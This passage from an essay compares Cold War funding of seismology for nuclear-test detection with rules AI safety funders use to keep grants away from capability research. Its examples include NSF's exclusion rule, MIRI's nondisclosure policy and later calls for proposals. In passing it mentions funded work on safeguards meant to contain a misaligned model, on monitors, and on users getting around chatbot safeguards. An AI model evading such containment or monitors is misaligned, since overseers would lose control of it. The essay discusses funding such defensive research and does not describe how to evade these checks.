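The pattern of pushes and pulls that separates an earthquake from an explosion also shows which way the rock slipped. Seismologists could therefore use the network's records to study how the Earth's crust moves. The share of inconsistent readings among those used to work out these movements fell from about 20% before the network to less than 1% afterwards.

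The most famous result concerned the long fractures that cut across ridges in the ocean floor. The two halves of a ridge often lie out of line on either side of a fracture. If new sea floor was spreading outwards from the ridge, the rock between the two halves should be sliding in the opposite direction to the one that would have dragged them out of line. Records from the network confirmed that it was. Seismologists also used the records to locate earthquakes more precisely, and found that they lie in narrow belts that mark the edges of the plates.

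Vela almost certainly brought this network forward by many years. Its $9 million contribution was 18 times what the federal government had spent on all seismology in 1957. Vela probably had a smaller effect on the theory of plate tectonics, because magnetic patterns in the sea floor also supported the theory. Without the network, geologists might have accepted it a few years later and with less confidence.

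Detection also improved. In 1959 the Berkner panel assumed that the Geneva system could detect underground explosions of about 5 kilotons and above. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the present international system, says the system can identify those of about 0.5 kilotons and above. The most useful new method for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes compared surface waves with the faster waves that travel through the Earth's interior, since a shallow earthquake usually makes much stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size.

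According to a session description from the Seismological Society of America, Vela and the programs that followed it provided the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. NORSAR's staff also helped design the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute.

### Did military money divert the science?

Historians of physics have long disagreed about how this kind of patronage affects a science. Wang (1995) contrasts the two main positions in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. Paul Forman argued that American physicists under military sponsorship had only "the illusion of autonomy". La Vie des idées (2022) summarizes his view as being that they had set out to understand the laws of nature but came to pursue technical feats and gadgets.

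Daniel Kevles thought that physics had grown broader and that most physicists were happy to contribute to national security. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he notes that particle physics flourished under defence agencies alongside fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) gives his view some support, drawing on the papers of scientists in quantum electronics and optics, who worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time.

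Scientists' happiness is weak evidence that their science was free. *Science on a Mission* (Watkins and Ohnesorge, 2023), a review of Naomi Oreskes's book of the same name about the US Navy and oceanography, describes how oceanographers later played down the military motives for their work. Some may have deceived themselves, in which case historians can't learn how free a science was just by asking its scientists.

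Seismology offers better evidence for both positions because the spending is on record. In Forman's favour, the money went to detecting bombs, not to protecting people from earthquakes. No official body called for a comprehensive earthquake research program until 1965, and Congress didn't create one until 1977, six years after a disastrous earthquake in California. ARPA later concentrated on building monitoring systems, and universities' share of the research shrank so much that in 1990 Congress moved some of the agency's money into a separate university program.

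Federal support for seismology had been tiny before Vela, so there was little earthquake research to divert. The people Vela supported could also move to other problems. Frank Press, who served on the Berkner panel and argued the American case in Geneva, chaired the committee that called for the 1965 earthquake program. Kevles's view fits the 1960s better, although Forman was right that the sponsor chose which questions came first. A harder test would compare this with a seismology that had received the same money without a mission, but no government was offering that.

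### Why the mission survived the growth

Vela's goals made it hard to pass off unrelated research as progress. American scientists knew the time, place and power of their own government's nuclear tests, so they could check a detection method against them. If the method mistook those explosions for earthquakes, everyone could see that it had failed.

Vela's measurable goal also gave the government a reason to shrink the program. Federal support in this area began to decline in 1964 as Vela met its research goals. The decline kept the program disciplined but hurt the seismograph network, which no other agency had a budget for. After the Defense Department withdrew, the National Science Foundation and others kept the network running with smaller sums. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit, although the whole network needed only about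 $860,000 a year.

Vela's by-products were harmless because a better map of the Earth's interior doesn't help anyone design a warhead. In stockpile stewardship, by contrast, the skills needed to check old warheads were also useful for designing new ones. Measurement doesn't explain why Vela's by-products were harmless, since many AI safety benchmarks have exact scores too, and a company can often raise them by building a more capable model. Vela had a similar overlap, because almost anything that improved seismology in general also improved detection.

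Sharing data openly helped the effort to detect nuclear tests as well as the science. A central office distributed microfilm copies of the network's records, which researchers in many countries used. Foreign scientists could therefore check American claims about what seismology could detect, which is important for a treaty that depends on other governments' trust.

Secrecy could have held seismology back, as it did oceanography. The Navy classified much of its data on the sea floor, and Watkins and Ohnesorge report that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics because scientists couldn't discuss the evidence openly. Because of the Navy's priorities, oceanographers also knew little about marine biology. When they later proposed to measure the ocean's temperature with loud pulses of sound, they were unprepared for objections that this might harm whales, according to *Exploring the Depths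 of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Navy kept its maps of the sea floor secret because they help submarines. Earthquake records revealed much less. Vela could be open largely because its by-products were harmless, so a more dangerous field couldn't expect the same result from copying its policy. Even in seismology, the Air Force kept secret its own network for detecting foreign tests.

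### Evasion and the uses of doubt

Research on detecting nuclear tests can also help someone hide them. In 1958, at the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, scientists at the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. With a reduction that large, the planned monitoring system might have missed a test 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Congress reprinted the RAND report in 1960, which made the idea available to any government.

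The Berkner panel also studied concealment. Berkner wrote in his *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (1959) that the theory needed experiments and that a complete evaluation would probably require nuclear explosions. A program meant to make a test ban possible thus created a reason for more tests, and Vela eventually set off several nuclear explosions. One of them, in Mississippi in 1966, showed that decoupling works, though its effect was much smaller than the theoretical maximum.

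It was still worth knowing that a test could be muffled. Monitors can't look for a muffled test unless they know what signal it produces, and a country that wanted to cheat could have worked out the basic idea for itself. But the research gave opponents of a ban a respectable argument that could never be completely answered, which was that some explosions would always be too small or too well hidden to detect, however good detection became.

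Officials also used uncertainty about the size of larger explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it stalled in the Senate amid accusations that the Soviet Union was cheating. Many seismologists thought that waves travelled more efficiently through the rock at the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, which would make Soviet tests look larger than they were. By the American formula of 1959, an extra 0.3 of magnitude doubles the estimated yield, so a legal 150-kiloton test could look like a 300-kiloton violation.

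Lynn Sykes, who had used the network's records to confirm how the ocean fractures move, was one of the seismologists who told Congress in the 1980s that monitoring worked. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at DARPA, which had run Vela and paid for the science that made a stricter treaty practical. The two countries ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990, after measuring explosions at each other's test sites. Van der Vink and Paine conclude in *The politics of verification* (1993) that the long negotiations showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

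A similar argument is now under way about much smaller explosions. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The CTBTO said its stations had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date, but noted that if the accusation was true, China had used decoupling.

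Trevithick reports that the conventional explosion the United States set off underground in Nevada that September imitated a decoupled test. The experiment should help monitors recognize a muffled explosion, but a cheating government could also use the results to learn how well the muffling works.

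## Grant rules and secrecy meant to keep capability work out

Vela's seismologists could publish freely because better earthquake records don't help anyone build a bomb. Funders of AI safety research can't assume its by-products are harmless, and some have tried to limit them from the start. A funder can refuse to pay for work that mostly improves AI performance, and a research group can keep its findings private.

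### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

OpenAI could spend its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy on any of its work. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems under stricter terms. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

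This is close to the distinction Hendrycks and Mazeika drew between a model that is safer because of a specific improvement and one that is safer only because it is more capable. But the rule excludes only projects in which better performance produces safety, not safety research that leads to better performance, which is how RLHF and the study of induction heads advanced capability.

RLHF would probably have qualified under NSF's rule. InstructGPT made up fewer facts because people had rated its answers, and its scores on several standard tests fell. Research on induction heads would have qualified easily, since NSF invited work that reverse-engineers models and even methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". The rule is better at stopping work on problems that larger models would solve anyway, such as some of the safety benchmarks whose scores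 rise with capability.

NSF made it hard to present unrelated work as safety research. Applicants had to define the safety property they wanted, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. Projects costing more than $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual AI system. But the review criteria did not cover what else the research might make possible. Under NSF's general criteria, advances in knowledge and American economic competitiveness count in a proposal's favour, so a reviewer could treat a gain in capability as a strength.

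Open Philanthropy had little power to correct this. It could observe the reviews and read reviewers' unsigned comments, but NSF chose the winners. NSF also agreed to share information from the grantees' annual and final reports, which describe accomplishments and publications. Open Philanthropy might learn about a capability by-product from these reports, but only if the researchers had noticed it and thought it worth mentioning.

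### What the program funded

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects.

| Universities | Planned research |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the data a model was trained on |
| Princeton | A monitor that watches robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keeping AI-controlled power systems safe during rare events |
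| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | A reinforcement learning framework with mathematical safety guarantees |
| Harvard | Assurances that generative AI will keep to its intended behaviour |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt safely to unexpected changes |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balancing safety against learning in unknown environments |
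| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software, followed by improvements |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Methods for assessing the safety of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing limits on what AI systems generate |

Judging by their summaries, all 11 projects comply with the rule. The Wisconsin project fits it especially well, because researchers already knew they could improve the detection of unusual data without making a model much more accurate. Princeton's monitor could make a robot safer without making it any better at its job.

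Other projects could improve both safety and capability. The Virginia team planned to find rare situations in which a self-driving car would fail and then improve the software to prevent those failures, which makes the car safer and also easier to sell. According to the university's GRASP Laboratory, one of the Pennsylvania projects would create a feedback loop to keep the whole system safe, and a robot that can explore without hurting anyone can also learn more. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* promises to make such systems more trustworthy and adaptable to the unknown, and a company would pay for adaptability even if it didn't care about safety.

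Funders can learn only a limited amount from descriptions like these. One NSF award abstract, posted by CPS-VO, an online community for engineers who study computer-controlled physical systems, promises "sound design principles that practitioners could leverage to achieve safety specifications". The phrase matches one in NSF's call except for two small words. Applicants naturally repeat a funder's language, so this isn't a sign of bad faith, but reviewers can't learn from the phrase what the research will do. They would learn much more from a before-and-after test of safety and capability.

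The awards probably did little to speed up the most capable AI models, but this is due more to the subjects of the projects than to the exclusion rule. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles or other physical systems, and only two are clearly about generative AI.

### MIRI's decision to publish less

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would share findings inside the institute, and MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

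In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy. MIRI wanted to understand concepts such as optimization well enough that people could think about alignment without talking nonsense. It also hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. A new general way to build AI could have advanced capability, even though MIRI wasn't trying to make the alternative faster or more efficient.

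Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell in advance how much MIRI's discoveries would contribute to AI capability. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, showing how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. If MIRI's discoveries resembled this, Soares thought it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't classify a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Discoveries like that might start new lines of capability research years later, and Soares thought this justified long delays before publication.

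He also argued that secrecy would make the research go faster. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capability they hadn't yet thought through. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Earlier, MIRI had worried about whether it was safe to release even its very abstract theory of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and assess the danger only if they wanted to publish.

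Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have trouble attracting and judging new researchers, get less outside criticism and give donors less evidence that its work deserved support. He was less worried about depriving other researchers of MIRI's results, because few of them used its work and many who read it misunderstood its purpose.

MIRI chose to make recruitment harder when it was already behind and badly needed recruits. It had wanted to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, but reported a gain of two when it began its fundraiser, four days after announcing its secrecy policy. The fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. These figures are too early to show how secrecy affected hiring or donations.

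In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In a December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported limited progress on the new directions, and its research leaders began looking for more promising ones. By early 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main work, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI's secrecy policy kept out people who might have found the weaknesses in its research sooner, and made it harder for other researchers to learn from what went wrong. It also left outsiders unable to judge whether MIRI had found anything dangerous enough to hide. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, though, because the research was speculative and most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail.

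The danger that MIRI's ideas would advance capability was probably small in any case. Soares acknowledged that they were less likely to do so if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing very advanced AI. The rapid progress since 2018 has come from deep learning, and companies had little reason to adopt an unproven alternative. Secrecy makes more sense for a specific finding that would immediately improve existing models.

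### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research. The main announcement set no general limit on research that might also advance AI capability, and left detailed criteria to a separate guide. It relied mostly on its choice of 21 research areas. It marked the areas Open Philanthropy especially wanted to fund, such as tests of whether safeguards could contain a misaligned model, and those where proposals would have to meet a higher standard.

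Choosing subjects carefully keeps out a lot of ordinary capability research, but it can't separate safety from capability within a subject. One of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas was training a language model to be very weak when it answers immediately and much stronger when it writes out a long chain of reasoning. The safety argument is that people can read the reasoning. But AI companies also wanted models that reason better at length, and OpenAI had released o1 only months earlier. A grantee could do exactly what Open Philanthropy asked and still produce a method that companies would use to make their models more capable.

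A careful grantmaker might notice this and ask for changes, but grantmakers have limited time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the average grant were $500,000 (an invented figure), the grantmaker would make at least 60 grants that year and have fewer than four working days for each, including time spent on rejected proposals. That is enough time to judge whether a project makes sense, but hardly enough to investigate how a competitor might use its results.

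A 2026 call for research on groups of interacting AI agents has a more explicit rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, individually or together, without a clear safety motivation. A project is out of scope "regardless of framing" if its main result is a more capable system and safety is an afterthought.

This rule is harder to evade than NSF's because it depends on what the project mainly produces. It would probably have excluded *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whose clearest result was better performance in mathematics. RLHF is a harder case because its inventors had a clear safety motivation and analysed safety from the start, but by 2022 their main product was a model that customers preferred. A reviewer in 2017 would have had good reason to approve the research, so reviewers would have caught the problem only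 by applying the rule again later.

Another criterion in the same call is whether commercial interests would neglect the work, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This partially tests what would happen without the grant, since a charitable grant adds little to safety if companies would have paid for the project anyway. The test should also reduce capability by-products, because companies usually want to fund work that improves their products. But it can fail when companies don't yet see an idea's commercial value, as happened with RLHF, and the grant may then bring the capability forward.

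The call's funders include Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences and a British government research agency, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Anthropic backs the Alignment Project, a grant program that the UK AI Security Institute started in 2025. Developers bring money and knowledge of current models to such programs. They would also benefit from any capability advances that result, so people outside these companies should decide whether a project produces too many.

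### Where earmarked money ends up

Economists have measured how far medical research money stays on its intended purpose. Most institutes within the National Institutes of Health (NIH) deal with a disease or a part of the body, so most grants are roughly earmarked. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) linked 153,076 grants made between 1980 and 2005 to the scientific papers that acknowledged them, and then to the patents that cited those papers.

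NIH may give more money to areas that are about to produce inventions anyway, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists therefore looked at proposals that narrowly succeeded or failed. Committees rank proposals within a scientific field, and each institute then funds its own applicants in order of rank until its money runs out. Among the 25 applications on either side of the cut-off, success is largely luck. A research area with four applications in this group would expect to win two grants. If it won three, it had a windfall of one grant, or about $1.6 million at the average size. The economists used these windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money.

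The economists found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents held by companies, though the margin of error runs from about zero to more than five. They also estimated the effect by disease, and found 1.4 more patents for the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 more for other diseases. These two figures add up to more than 2.7 because the economists estimated them separately. For example, a cancer institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that turns out to help people who work on regrowing tissue.

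Earmarking can still direct research even when more than half of the measured benefit goes elsewhere. The study covered 17 institutes, so the 2.2 patents were spread over 16 others, or about 0.14 each. The intended disease gained about ten times that average, though the comparison is rough because a few institutes don't specialize in a disease.

These proportions don't transfer to AI. Patents are a poor measure of AI progress, because companies can use a method from a published paper without patenting anything. The medical results also spread slowly. Only a fifth of the grants from the early 1980s produced research cited in a patent within ten years, whereas Fu and colleagues used the work on induction heads in a new design within months.

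When cancer research unexpectedly helps people with another disease, its funder is pleased. AI safety research has fewer alternative uses than cancer research, and the most profitable is making AI more capable. Its spillover benefits would therefore go mostly to the one use the funder wanted to avoid.

### The price of changing direction

A funder may also hope to move researchers from capability work to safety work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when NIH offers money for research on a particular topic. He measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

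Scientists were more likely to apply for grants when more money was available, but how closely the topic matched their own work mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In an earlier version of the study, whose summary is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The usual amount was therefore about $330,000 a year. The published version gives no dollar figure in its summary but still concludes that the cost is large. It adds that targeted funding may be worth the extra cost because it attracts more productive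 scientists.

NSF's AI safety grants were worth up to about $270,000 a year for smaller projects and $375,000 for larger ones. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change topics as the scientists Myers studied, grants of this size would mostly attract people who already worked on something similar. They could still do useful safety research with the money, but NSF wouldn't be drawing many people away from capability work. A rejected applicant might also get a company to pay for the same project. The exclusion rule would then have kept NSF's money out of capability work without preventing that work.

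AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than biologists, because they don't need to replace laboratory equipment or breed new animals, and safety and capability researchers use much of the same software. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do valuable work. But researchers can switch away just as easily, as the founders of Mechanize did when they went from forecasting AI to selling tools for training it.

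Rewriting a proposal is also much easier than changing a research program. Myers's results suggest that many applicants to a new safety program will want to keep doing roughly what they did before. Some will describe that work in the funder's preferred terms, and may sincerely believe the description. A rule for judging proposals by the planned work rather than its framing is therefore worth having, provided that somebody has time to apply it.

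### The risk of funding irrelevant work

Strict rules might push funders towards research so remote from real AI systems that it does no good. MIRI's experience gives some support to this objection. Soares expected most people outside the institute to regard its work as "of academic interest but of no practical interest", and the work didn't succeed by MIRI's own standards either. NSF's program excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers. That would have ruled out most work on stopping users from getting around a chatbot's safeguards, a subject Open Philanthropy listed among its favourites by 2025.

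A rule against capability work doesn't necessarily keep researchers away from real systems. NSF required its larger projects to test their methods on actual systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes both capability work and "toy systems" from its call, and wants researchers to study agents built on frontier models in realistic conditions. In its version of the call, Schmidt Sciences says that stylized games have important limitations and asks for test environments in which agents use realistic tools, keep memories and interact over long periods.

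Such environments could also help companies train better agents, as capability tests can, but funders would lose more by avoiding realistic systems altogether.

The amounts of money support the same conclusion. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had committed about 20,000 times as much to computing as Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call. Grants as small as Open Philanthropy's are unlikely to speed up AI by paying for ordinary experiments. They could do so by producing an unusually useful technique that companies copy, but reviewers will rarely be able to recognize one in a proposal. A funder is more likely to notice such a technique when the first results arrive, and can still change the next stage of the project or discuss how widely to publish.
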